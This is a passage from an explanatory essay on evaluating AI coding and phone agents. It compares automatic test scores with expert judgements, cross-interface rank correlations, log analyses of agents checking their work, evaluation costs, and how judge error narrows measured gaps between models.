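METR compared automatic test results with maintainers' judgements of the same patches. GPT-5 had 61 patches that passed the automatic tests and Claude Opus 4 had 60, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality. METR also estimated that maintainers' acceptance rates improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. The estimate falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were the best available at release. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether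 automatic scores exaggerate the pace of progress.

*Claw-Anything* makes another comparison possible. It reports results for nine models on 150 tasks that need only a command line and 50 that also involve a phone's screen. Four of the models show how different the results can be:

| Model | Command line only | Command line and phone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.2% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 7.3% |
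| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.1% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.0% | 18.0% |

Across all nine models, the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.16, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Someone who chose a phone assistant by its command-line score could easily choose badly. But with only nine models the estimate is very uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.7. Both groups of tasks also come from one benchmark with one harness, so the comparison tests whether results carry over to a new interface, not whether short answers predict long projects.

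The same calculation for the two versions of FrontierCode gives a rank correlation of 0.66 across the six models. A fairly high correlation is unsurprising because both versions measure whether a maintainer would accept the code. With only six models, the estimate is even less certain.

A better study would run the same agents on a constrained benchmark and on a large set of open-ended projects. People would mark the projects without knowing which agent did them. The study would need many agents. If it found a correlation of 0.7 between the two sets of scores, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.1 to 0.9 with nine agents and about 0.5 to 0.8 with 40. The agents should also be fairly close in ability, because a mixture of very weak and very strong agents would produce a high correlation that was little help in choosing between two good ones.

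### Logs, costs and judges

A stronger argument for constrained tests is that their logs contain much more than the score. The leaderboard's team used a language model to search 1,634 logs from three automatically marked benchmarks. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, almost every run included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent eventually succeeded. Agents that checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Agents that recovered from a failed call or a missed instruction were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed as those that did not.

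An agent that is already doing well may have more time to check its work, so these patterns don't prove that checking caused the success. After the team adjusted for differences between models, benchmarks and tasks, checking was still associated with 1.87 times the odds of success, and recovery from an error with 1.58 times. A buyer who cares about reliability could learn a lot from such figures without paying for an open-ended test, although logs record only what the agent's tools allowed it to do.

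Constrained runs are also much cheaper. The leaderboard's runs cost an average of $1.84 each, a tiny fraction of what the App Store experiment cost. Open-ended evaluations also take more staff time. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an expert usually has to judge the work, which limits who can run such evaluations or interpret them. FrontierCode's contributors do much of that work when they design the tasks. They spent more than 40 hours on each of 150 tasks, but they don't have to review every new model's patches.

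Expert judges also disagree. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected nearly a third of the human patches their projects had once accepted. Judging errors make it harder to tell models apart. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of good work and 20% of bad work. If one model does good work 60% of the time and another 40%, the judge will accept 56% of the first model's work and 44% of the second's. The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 12, and the evaluator needs nearly three times as many tasks to detect it with the same confidence.
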